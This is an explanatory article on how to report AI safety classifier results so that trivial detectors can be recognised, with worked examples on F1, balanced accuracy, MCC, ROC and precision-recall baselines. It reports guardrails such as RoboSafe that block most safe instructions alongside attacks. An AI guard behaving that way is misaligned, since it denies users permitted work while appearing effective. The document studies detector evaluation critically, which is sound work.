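# How to report safety classifier results so that trivial classifiers can be recognised

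## Safety classifiers and the ways they can be trivial

A safety classifier, also called a guard or detector, is a model that labels a piece of text, or the record of what an AI agent has done, as harmful or harmless. Developers run one alongside a chatbot or an agent and block, log or review whatever it flags. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines a guard as an auxiliary model that assesses the inputs or outputs of a primary language model without modifying that model. Many current guards follow the pattern of Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. According to *ToolSafe* (2026), Meta built it by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model to sort prompts and responses under a list of harm categories.

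People usually judge a guard by its score on a test set, a collection of texts already labelled harmful or harmless. But on some test sets, a rule that flags every text scores well, and so does a model that has only learned which dataset each text came from. Both are trivial classifiers, meaning that their output carries no information about harm, or only information that leaked in from how the test set was built. Spotting one takes a little arithmetic, starting from a classifier's inputs and outputs.

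### Inputs, scores and thresholds

Prompts are the most familiar input. A classifier that reads prompts should detect requests for harmful help and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. A classifier that reads responses should detect harmful material the chatbot has produced. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain dangerous instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers separately.

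Applications that let a model read emails, web pages or files are also vulnerable to prompt injection, where an outsider can redirect the model by planting instructions in that material. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) describes a common defence in which a detector scores the incoming document and the application trusts, flags or blocks it based on that score.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a mail client or a payment service. It leaves a record of the tools it called, the arguments it passed and the results it got back. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) scores the whole record after the session ends. The guardrails examined in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) check each action the agent proposes before it takes effect.

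A safety classifier outputs a label, a score, or both. Qwen3Guard, an open family of guard models, picks one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and names a category of harm. Most test sets have only two classes, so evaluators must decide whether to count "controversial" as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for both, calling the first loose mode and the second strict mode.

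Many detectors give a score instead. The operator picks a threshold θ, and the detector flags a text when its score reaches θ. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, choose θ so that only 5% of a set of harmless prompts score above it, or 1% in a stricter setting. Abbasi and colleagues choose it so that the detector catches 80% of the harmful examples in the training data. Either way, θ depends on the texts used to choose it.

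*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes whether a classifier tends to score harmful texts higher than harmless ones from whether it makes good allow-or-block decisions at a given threshold. A confusion matrix summarises those decisions.

### The confusion matrix

For example, a classifier might be tested on 300 harmful prompts and 700 harmless ones, and flag 240 of the harmful prompts and 70 of the harmless ones. The confusion matrix counts the prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the classifier flagged them.

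| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 240 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Harmless | 70 (false positives) | 630 (true negatives) | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means harmful. That is the usual convention, and *AgentAuditor* (2025) follows it for agent records as Wu and colleagues do for text. Five quantities come out of the table:

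- Prevalence (π) is the share of examples that are harmful: 300/1,000 = 0.30. In a test set the builder chooses it. In real use nobody does, and often nobody knows it.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags: 240/300 = 0.80.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless examples that the classifier flags: 70/700 = 0.10. One minus this is the specificity, 0.90.
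- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful: 240/310 = 0.77.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.77 × 0.80 / (0.77 + 0.80) = 0.79.

The harmonic mean of two numbers is closer to the smaller one, so F1 is near zero whenever precision or recall is. In counts, F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, here 480/610, or 0.79. This fraction leaves out the 630 harmless prompts that the classifier correctly identified. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this omission as the reason F1 alone cannot measure whether a model tells the two classes apart. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. If it is the harmless class, the same thousand decisions give 1,260/1,390, or 0.91.

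The operator's choice of cut-off also changes these numbers, sometimes by a lot. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the largest Qwen3Guard gets an F1 of 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode, with the same underlying labels.

### Why precision depends on the test set

Recall uses only the top row of the table and the FPR uses only the row below it, so each is a rate within one class. Precision uses a column, which includes both classes, so it also depends on the class proportions that the builder of the test set set up.

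The dependence is easy to write down. Let N be the number of texts. Of these, πN are harmful, and the classifier flags a fraction TPR of them, which gives πN·TPR correct flags. The other (1−π)N are harmless, and the classifier flags a fraction FPR of those, which gives (1−π)N·FPR false alarms. Precision is correct flags divided by all flags. N cancels, which leaves

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR)

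For the running example this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 0.77, as before.

Suppose the builder had included 1,400 harmless prompts of the same sort instead of 700. The same classifier would flag about 140 of them. Recall would stay at 0.80 and the FPR at 0.10, but precision would fall to 240/380, or 0.63, and F1 would fall to 0.71.

That example assumes the extra harmless prompts are of the same sort as the original ones. Abbasi and colleagues also use this formula, and they state that it assumes the distribution of scores within each class stays the same when prevalence changes. If the original harmless prompts were requests for recipes and the extra ones were questions about medication overdoses, the FPR could well be different, and someone would have to measure it again before using the formula.

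### Three kinds of trivial classifier

A constant classifier gives every text the same label. "Always unsafe" has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1. "Always safe" has 0 for both, and its precision is undefined because it flags nothing. Neither can distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones, but on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records, Wang and colleagues found that "always unsafe" gets a higher F1 than five of 21 real models.

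A random scorer gives each text a random number. If its threshold is set to flag 31% of the 1,000 prompts, the same total as in the running example, it will flag on average 93 of the 300 harmful prompts and 217 of the 700 harmless ones, so its TPR and FPR will both average 0.31. The actual rates will vary around that value, more so on a small test set.

Constant and random classifiers both have a TPR equal to their FPR. When both rates are r, the precision formula gives πr / r = π, so the share of harmful texts among those flagged is the same as in the whole test set, 0.30 here. These classifiers are therefore not hard to recognise, as long as the evaluation includes both classes and reports both rates.

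The remaining kind of trivial classifier responds to the source, format or length of a text instead of its harm, and the confusion matrix does not reveal this. For example, the 300 harmful prompts might come from a jailbreak collection full of long role-play set-ups, and the 700 harmless ones from a list of short everyday questions. A rule that flags any prompt over 150 words might then flag 240 of the harmful prompts and 70 of the harmless ones. This gives the same confusion matrix as the running example, with an F1 of 0.79 and a TPR well above the FPR, although the rule measures only length.

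Abbasi and colleagues found a similar problem with trained detectors. One design reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on the agent benchmark AgentDojo. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example outscores a random harmless one, so a random scorer gets 0.5.) When trained on a different benchmark, AgentDrift, none of their detectors, including this design, ranked AgentDojo's records better than chance. A failure to transfer does not by itself prove that a detector relied on incidental features, since the two benchmarks also differ in how they construct attacks and in what they count as an attack. But the team also found that surface content, such as the generating program's templates or fixed attack strings, was enough to separate the classes within each benchmark.

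Developers of safety classifiers try to train out reliance on surface features. The Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the verb alone would not trigger an unsafe label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data meant to remove a "script-to-label shortcut", in which non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score.

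### How a working guard becomes trivial on some data

A well-made product can still fall into one of these classes, because triviality depends on both the classifier and the data. A guard that works on one dataset can be close to constant or random on another.

A classifier can become trivial because of its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on curated harmless prompts, then applied them to prompts from real users. For one detector, MTK, which works from a chatbot's internal states, the FPR rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the chatbot. MTK was still not labelling every prompt "unsafe", but it had moved closer to doing so. If every score on the new inputs falls on the same side of θ, the classifier is constant on those inputs. This can happen even when harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones, in which case a new threshold would fix the problem.

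A classifier can be trivial for reasons other than its threshold. *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports 100% precision and 1.0% recall for ShieldGemma-27B, a guard from Google, on the agent records of R-Judge. Every flag was correct, but the model raised so few that in practice it was an "always safe" classifier. Wu and colleagues found that smaller ShieldGemma models flagged far too many prompts and responses. Google designed the family to detect sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A record of an agent sending a file to the wrong address may contain none of these.

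Language is another way. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three guard models on implicit hate speech and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, all three had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.59, barely better than a random scorer. A plain keyword list flagged nothing at all in the romanised Hindi, because its Hindi entries are in the native script. On that language the list simply is "always safe". (Hate speech is not what the guard models are for. They judge requests to a chatbot, so their results here say little about how they do at their own job.)

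A language's place on a guard's list of supported languages is weak evidence that the guard works in it. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 of them make up about 94% of its training data. Hindi is not among the 13, so a lack of training data may explain the guards' poor results in Hindi. But Arabic is among them, with a larger share than German, and the 8B Qwen3Guard still scored only 0.59 in Arabic against 0.78 in German. PolyGuard, another of the three guards, was also trained on both Arabic and Hindi.

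Finally, a classifier can be trivial because of how software reads its output, regardless of what the model has learned. Many guards write their verdict as text, and separate software extracts the label; *SalamahBench* (2026), for instance, describes pattern matching for Qwen3Guard's output. When the text does not fit the pattern, the software may assign a default label. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a filter against data leaks from coding agents. The filter blocks the prompt whenever the classifier times out, returns an error or produces unreadable output, on the grounds that a leak is worse than an interruption.

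Counting unreadable outputs as "unsafe" is a reasonable choice for a product, but in an evaluation it mixes a constant classifier into the one under test. Suppose a fifth of the outputs in the running example were unreadable, evenly across both classes, and each counted as "unsafe". The classifier would then flag 252 of the 300 harmful prompts and 196 of the 700 harmless ones. Its FPR would rise from 0.10 to 0.28, and its recall from 0.80 to 0.84. A fifth is plausible, since Wang and colleagues excluded one general-purpose model from their R-Judge results because 21% of its output was unparseable. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), on the neighbouring task of classifying security logs, notes that the evaluation script finishes without an error, and that the only way to find the problem is to read the raw outputs.

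## What a constant or random classifier would score

The scores of a classifier that ignores its input depend only on the prevalence of positives in the test set and on how often the classifier flags. A reader can therefore compute them from a paper's description of its data, without running a model. Some metrics give all such classifiers the same value, while others give one of them a score that would look respectable in a results table.

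### Chance values of the usual metrics

A random classifier flags each text as unsafe with probability q, whatever the text contains. "Always unsafe" is the case q = 1, and "always safe" is the case q = 0. On average, the classifier's recall and FPR both equal q. If π is the share of unsafe texts in the test set, then on average πq of the test set are true positives, π(1−q) are false negatives, (1−π)q are false positives and (1−π)(1−q) are true negatives. Putting these four shares into a metric's definition gives its chance value.

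Three of the metrics below are new. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the harmless class. Youden's J is TPR minus FPR, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the classifier's labels, with each label written as 0 or 1. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the four counts,

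MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

| Metric | Coin that flags at rate q | "Always unsafe" | "Always safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | πq + (1−π)(1−q) | π | 1−π |
| Precision | π | π | undefined |
| Recall | q | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 2πq/(π+q) | 2π/(1+π) | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | πq/(π+q) + (1−π)(1−q)/(2−π−q) | π/(1+π) | (1−π)/(2−π) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
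| MCC | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The coin column gives averages and holds for q strictly between 0 and 1.

Accuracy is the metric best known for making trivial classifiers look good. In the running example, 30% of the prompts are harmful, so a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 70% of the time and catches no harmful prompts. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), which studies models compressed until each weight has one of three values, found the same problem on three ordinary language benchmarks, where raw accuracy looked strong although the output was always the same label. The study counts a task as a demonstrated ability only if accuracy beats both chance and the majority label, and balanced accuracy beats chance, each by two standard errors. With 300 harmful and 700 harmless prompts, two standard errors on a fair coin's balanced accuracy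 are about 0.035, so a balanced accuracy of 0.53 could easily be luck.

For any coin with q between 0 and 1, the numerator of the MCC is zero. A constant classifier also leaves one column of the confusion matrix empty, which makes the denominator zero, so its MCC is undefined without a convention. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) puts a small number ε in the empty cells and proposes an MCC of 0, because the formula tends to 0 as ε shrinks. The convention is awkward when the test set contains only harmful texts, because "always unsafe" then fills a single cell of the matrix and is assigned an MCC of 1. Balanced accuracy and J are undefined on such a set, since there are no harmless texts from which to compute an FPR.

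A random classifier can score at most 0.5 on macro-F1 when there are two classes. It reaches that score when the rate at which it flags items, q, equals the prevalence of harmful items, π. Its F1 is then π for the harmful class and 1−π for the harmless class, which average 0.5 at any prevalence. With more than two classes, researchers have to compute the chance value for their own dataset. *CHD-Bench* (2026), a test of diagnosing heart defects from scans, does this by reporting two baselines alongside the models' macro-F1. One calls every defect present, and the other calls each defect at random at its usual frequency. A baseline that doesn't use the scan reaches a mean of 0.20. Three of the general-purpose models scored between 0.18 and 0.23, and without the baselines a reader could mistake 0.23 for weak but real skill. Four specialised medical models scored below the random baseline.

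### The F1 floor

The denominator of F1, twice the true positives plus both kinds of error, is just the number of flagged texts plus the number of harmful texts. For the coin these are shares of q and π, so

F1 = 2πq / (π + q)

With π fixed, q/(π+q) grows as q grows, so the coin's F1 is highest when it flags everything (q = 1), where it equals 2π/(1+π). This score is a floor in the sense that anyone can get it without reading the texts.

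| Prevalence π | F1 of "always unsafe" | F1 of a fair coin | F1 of a coin with q = π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In the running example, the classifier's F1 of 0.79 is comfortably above the floor of 0.46. If 90% of the test set were harmful, the same F1 would fall well below that set's floor.

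The F1 of a random baseline depends on how often it flags. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies moral values in text, uses a random classifier that flags as often as positives occur, and derives that its F1 equals the prevalence. For the label "liberty", 19% of the examples are positive, so the baseline is 0.19. Flagging everything would score 0.32. A classifier that scored 0.25 would beat the printed baseline, but so would a random classifier that flagged more often.

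The F1 of a trivial classifier also depends on which class is treated as positive. If the harmless class is positive, a classifier that always answers "safe" scores 2 × 0.7/1.7, or 0.82, in the running example. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) asks authors to state the positive class with every F1.

A classifier can score below the floor without being trivial. If the classifier in the running example, with its recall of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10, is tested on 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, it flags 720 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. Its F1 is 1,440/1,630, or 0.88, while "always unsafe" gets 0.95. The classifier is as good as it was before, but F1 on this test set doesn't reflect that, because missing 180 harmful prompts lowers F1 more than flagging all 100 harmless ones.

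### What happens when someone tunes a threshold for F1

Evaluators often choose a detector's threshold by trying many and keeping the one with the best F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the classifier is uninformative, the threshold chosen this way flags everything, at any prevalence above zero.

If a classifier gives all n texts the same score, the scores cannot distinguish them, so the only choice is the number to flag, c. If a of the texts are harmful, each flagged text is harmful with probability a/n, and the expected number of true positives is c·a/n. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by a + c. Since a + c does not depend on which texts are flagged, expected F1 is 2(a/n)·c/(a+c). This increases with c, so flagging all n texts maximises expected F1.

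They also show that when scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of texts scored 0.3 are harmful, the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1. Flagging one more text whose chance of being harmful is s adds 2s to the expected numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator, which raises F1 above its current value F only if 2s is greater than F. For a near-perfect classifier, the threshold is close to 0.5. For an uninformative one in the running example, every prompt scores 0.30 and the best F1 is 0.46, so the threshold is 0.23 and the classifier flags all thousand prompts.

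A worse detector therefore flags more after its threshold is tuned for F1. Lipton and colleagues observed this in a system that assigns 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles. When the system had lost the features needed to identify a rare heading, the F1-optimal threshold made it assign that heading often.

The thresholds searched to find a "best F1" include one that flags everything, so the result cannot be below 2π/(1+π) on the data used for tuning, where π is the proportion of positive examples. On a balanced test set this minimum is 0.67, so a best F1 of 0.68 is 0.01 above what an uninformative detector would score after the same tuning.

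### The audit of R-Judge

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of trivial baseline can matter. Human annotators labelled each of the benchmark's agent records safe or unsafe. The model under test reads a record, writes an analysis and gives a verdict. The paper ranks 11 models by F1 and includes a random baseline of 0.513, the F1 of a fair coin when 52.7% of records are unsafe. Four models beat that baseline. Only GPT-4o, at 0.745, beats the 0.69 that a classifier would score by labelling every record unsafe, a baseline the table leaves out.

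Two values in the baseline row also seem to be swapped. The row gives the coin 0.563 on deliberate attacks and 0.491 on accidental risks, the two parts of the benchmark. The recall and specificity figures in the same table fit 200 unsafe records out of 414 for attacks and 100 out of 155 for accidental risks. With those counts, the formula gives 0.491 for attacks and 0.563 for accidental risks.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran R-Judge and three other agent-safety benchmarks to test whether a developer could use one in place of another. They used the official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The R-Judge files they downloaded contain 571 records (301 unsafe and 270 benign), two more than the original paper describes. A classifier that always answers "unsafe" would therefore get an F1 score of 602/872, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested on R-Judge scored lower, between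 0.30 and 0.57.

The audit prints specificity and balanced accuracy for 18 of the models. Recall and F1 follow from these, to within rounding:

| Classifier | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
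| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Llama-3.1-8B called nearly every record unsafe. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never raised a false alarm but missed nearly half of the unsafe records. Their F1 scores are level, and o3-mini beats the constant classifier by 0.012, which is less than the typical sampling error of an F1 in the audit (0.018).

Of the five models below the floor, Mistral-Nemo clearly discriminates between safe and unsafe records. Claude-3-Haiku has a balanced accuracy of 0.51 with a sampling error of about 0.02, so its performance on these records can't be distinguished from random guessing. Wang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the evidence when they say that all five models discriminate. This doesn't change the main result that a model that can tell the two classes apart may rank below a classifier that ignores the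 records.

The choice of metric also changed what the benchmark seemed to measure. Across 20 models, F1 on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For specificity, the share of harmless records correctly labelled safe, the correlation was only 0.16. More knowledgeable models were hardly better at recognising harmless records, so a reader who saw only F1 would overestimate how much better they are at judging safety.

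F1 is still the usual score. *RePolicy* (2026), a method for choosing which safety policy to apply to an agent's record, uses unsafe-class F1 on R-Judge and five other benchmarks, though its evaluation code keeps the full counts.

### When the headline is a detection rate

A high detection rate on its own is even easier to achieve with a trivial classifier, because one that always answers "unsafe" scores 100%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. (This is a different team from the one that audited R-Judge.) The team attached six guardrails to the same embodied agent, a language model that controls a robot, in this case a simulated one doing household tasks. They tested each guardrail on 300 unsafe instructions, rewritten with five kinds of jailbreak, and on 300 safe ones.

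RoboSafe, which checks every action against rules that a language model writes for the situation, had the best defence of the guardrails. With GPT-4o as the agent's planner, 7.24% of attacks got past it, compared with 22.08% for the runner-up. RoboSafe also stopped 91.00% of the safe instructions.

The benchmark's figures for four of the guardrails can be turned into J, and into the F1 they would get on equal numbers of attacks and safe instructions:

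| Guardrail (text input only) | Attacks stopped | Safe instructions stopped | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSafe | 93% | 91% | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, on the instruction | 60% | 3% | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| EMBGuard, on the plan | 62% | 31% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| AgentSpec | 20% | 3% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Block everything | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.67 |

As a detector, RoboSafe was almost equivalent here to stopping every instruction. It cut the share of attacks that ended in real harm from 48% to 6%, but it also cut the share of safe tasks completed from 65% to 11%. F1 would still have ranked it above EMBGuard and AgentSpec, which both separate attacks from safe instructions much better. The pattern was the same but less extreme with DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner, where RoboSafe stopped 77% of attacks and 75% of safe instructions. The benchmark rightly gives equal prominence to results on attacks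 and on safe instructions, and RoboSafe comes last in its overall ranking.

The abstract of *RoboSafe* (2025) reports a very different result, a 36.8% reduction in hazardous actions with task performance close to the original. In the body, guarded agents completed 89% of safe tasks, against 96% without a guard. Both papers take their instructions from the same collection and use the same simulator. But in *RoboSafe*'s tests the guard also received images of the scene and worked with three other agent designs, while the benchmark ran it on text with a planner that writes out low-level actions directly. Neither paper shows which difference explains the gap in results. *RoboSafe* also identifies the same fault in a rival, ThinkSafe. It let only 7.6% of hazardous plans run to completion, the second-best result in the test, but its agents finished only 24% of the safe tasks.

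### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators should choose a "judge" model by its balanced accuracy rather than its F1 or accuracy. The judge labels the responses of several chatbots, and the evaluator uses the labels to compare how often each chatbot breaks a policy.

Their central argument is a two-line derivation. Suppose a chatbot breaks the policy in a share x of its responses. The judge catches a fraction TPR of those and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the rest, so the share it reports is

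y = TPR·x + FPR·(1−x)

If two chatbots' true rates differ by Δx, their measured rates will differ by (TPR − FPR)·Δx, or J·Δx. A judge with J = 0.7 shrinks every real difference to 70% of its size, and one with J = 0 gives the same rate for every chatbot. J is therefore the quantity that matters for the comparison. Balanced accuracy gives the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither depends on the share of positives in the labelled set used to test the judge, or on which class is treated as positive.

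Prevalence can change F1 drastically. A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.842 when half the texts are harmful and 0.016 when one in a thousand is. *Performance metrics in machine learning* gives these values and shows MCC falling from 0.704 to 0.074. Balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both cases.

Collot and colleagues give an example from safety work in which F1 and balanced accuracy rank two judges differently. On 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations, Judge A had a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and Judge B had 0.57 and 0.92. B scores higher on F1 (0.47 to 0.45), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each used to rank five chatbots. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the chatbots best 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy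 and 61.7% for F1.

### Objections

F1 comes from information retrieval, where it makes sense to leave out the true negatives. A search engine that returns ten documents has correctly excluded millions, and counting those would make any engine look excellent. Some safety tasks are similar. If a detector has to mark the injected passage inside a web page, the number of passages it correctly leaves unmarked depends on how the page is divided, so precision and recall have a fixed meaning but the FPR does not. But most guards label a whole prompt, response or record, and the evaluator knows exactly how many harmless ones there were. In these cases, including R-Judge, there is little reason to leave out the true negatives.

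A more serious problem is that balanced accuracy barely changes when an already low FPR falls further. With recall at 0.80, cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% raises balanced accuracy only from 0.895 to 0.8995, yet it reduces false alarms on a million harmless prompts from 10,000 to 1,000. Raising recall by 0.9 percentage points would increase balanced accuracy by the same amount.

In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) prefer the MCC because, unlike J, it is high only when most flags are correct. In one of their cases, positives are very rare, recall is 0.99 and specificity is 0.95, so J is 0.94. If positives make up 1% of the test set, only one flag in six is correct, and the MCC is 0.40. However, the MCC depends on prevalence, π. They show that it equals J multiplied by √(π(1−π)/(β(1−β))), where β is the share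 of texts the classifier flags. They accept that if the builder of the test set chose π arbitrarily, as is common, the MCC will not describe the classifier's performance anywhere else.

Balanced accuracy can mislead when FPRs are low, even in the job for which Collot and colleagues recommend it. In their second example, Judge A has a recall of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.025, and Judge B has a recall of 0.20 and no false positives. J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, so they call A the better judge. Suppose two chatbots break the policy in 1% and 2% of responses. Judge A would report violation rates of 2.73% and 2.95%, and Judge B would report 0.2% and 0.4%. The gap is slightly wider with A, but A's false alarms make the sampling noise about three times as large, so the evaluator would need about seven times as many responses to see the difference equally clearly. J measures how much of the true difference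 remains in the reported rates, but doesn't account for sampling noise. The simulation would seldom have included such cases, because it drew each judge's TPR and FPR evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1, and the chatbots' violation rates from 1% to 50%.

### Printing both error rates

Researchers don't need to settle the disagreement over which single number to use before publishing a result. Chicco and colleagues point out that a reader can rebuild the whole confusion matrix from the test set's size and prevalence, the TPR and the specificity. A reader who has these four values can therefore compute any metric in the table above and its chance value.

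A single score does not determine a classifier's recall and FPR. At the running example's prevalence of 0.30, a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.79. So does one that catches 65% of harmful prompts with no false alarms, and one that catches all of them but flags 23% of the harmless ones. Similarly, the example's balanced accuracy of 0.85 fits anything from a recall of 0.70 with no false alarms to a recall of 1 with an FPR of 0.30. These differences would matter a great deal to a company that blocks whatever its guard flags.

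Collot and colleagues considered reporting recall and specificity as a pair but decided against it, because one judge may have higher recall and another higher specificity. This is a fair reason to want one number when a script has to pick a judge, though they still advise looking at the confusion matrix and each class's error rates alongside it. When each of two guards is better on one of the rates, the choice between them depends on how bad it is to miss an attack and how bad it is to block a customer, and evaluators usually know neither.

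## Reading ROC and precision-recall curves against the right baseline

F1, balanced accuracy and the MCC describe a detector at one threshold. When a detector gives every text a score, an evaluator can instead plot its results across all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Papers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, usually estimated by AP), or both. A random scorer gets an AUROC of about 0.5 on any test set, but its AP is about π, the share of harmful texts in the set. The same AP can therefore be far above chance on one test set and no better than chance on another.

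### How one threshold traces both curves

In this example, a detector ranks ten prompts, three of them harmful, from the highest score to the lowest. The threshold starts above the top score, where the detector flags nothing, and moves down past one prompt at a time.

| Prompt the threshold has just passed | Recall (TPR) | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, harmful | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, harmless | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
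| 3, harmful | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 4, harmless | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5, harmless | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 6, harmful | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 7, harmless | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8, harmless | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 9, harmless | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10, harmless | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Each row gives one point on each curve. The ROC curve starts at (0, 0). It moves up at every harmful prompt and right at every harmless one. The precision-recall curve moves right only at harmful prompts and drops at harmless ones, which gives it a sawtooth shape.

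A harmful prompt can be paired with a harmless one in 21 ways, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. AP adds up the precision at each row, weighted by how much recall has risen since the row before. Only harmful prompts raise recall, so AP is the average of the precisions at their rows (1.00, 0.67 and 0.50), which is 0.72.

Both curves use the same TPR and FPR pairs, and the precision-recall curve also uses the prevalence. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) shows that if one detector's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere, the same holds for their precision-recall curves. AUROC and AP can therefore disagree about which of two detectors is better only if their ROC curves cross.

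### What a random scorer draws

A random scorer's TPR and FPR are equal on average at every threshold, so its ROC curve is the diagonal, with an area of 0.5. Its precision stays at π, the share of harmful texts, so its precision-recall curve is a flat line at π, and the area under it is also π. On a real test set, a random scorer's average precision (AP) varies around π, and it varies widely if there are few harmful texts.

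Every precision-recall curve ends at the point (1, π), however good the detector, because the lowest threshold flags everything. A reader can therefore find the baseline on a plot even when a paper leaves out the class counts. But if the software stops drawing as soon as recall reaches 1, the last point is too high. In the ten-prompt example, it would be at 0.50 instead of 0.30. Sameni shows that the height of the curve's left end is the chance that a text with an extremely high score is harmful, which can be anything from 0 to 1. On a small test set, this height depends on only one or two texts.

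### AP 0.60 at two prevalences

Suppose two papers each report an AP of 0.60. In the first, 55% of the test set is harmful, so a random scorer would get about 0.55 and the detector is barely better than chance. In the second, 7% is harmful and the detector is far above its baseline of 0.07. A simple rescaling puts a random scorer at 0 and a perfect one at 1:

rescaled AP = (AP − π) / (1 − π)

This gives 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, for the first detector and 0.53/0.93, or 0.57, for the second. The AUROCs would also differ greatly. If both ROC curves have the form FPR = TPR^k, for which the AUROC is k/(k+1), the first detector has an AUROC of about 0.55 and the second about 0.85.

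Rescaling fixes the position of the baseline, but it does not remove the effect of prevalence. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, rewrites the precision formula given earlier in terms of r, the number of harmful texts divided by the number of harmless ones:

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r)

When r falls, the curve drops at every recall where the FPR is above zero. Williams tested this on artificial data. He applied the formula to the curve for 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives to predict the curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives, and the prediction agreed well with the measured curve.

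For a detector with the ROC curve FPR = TPR³, and so an AUROC of 0.75 throughout, the formula gives:

| Prevalence π | Precision at recall 0.5 | AP | Rescaled AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

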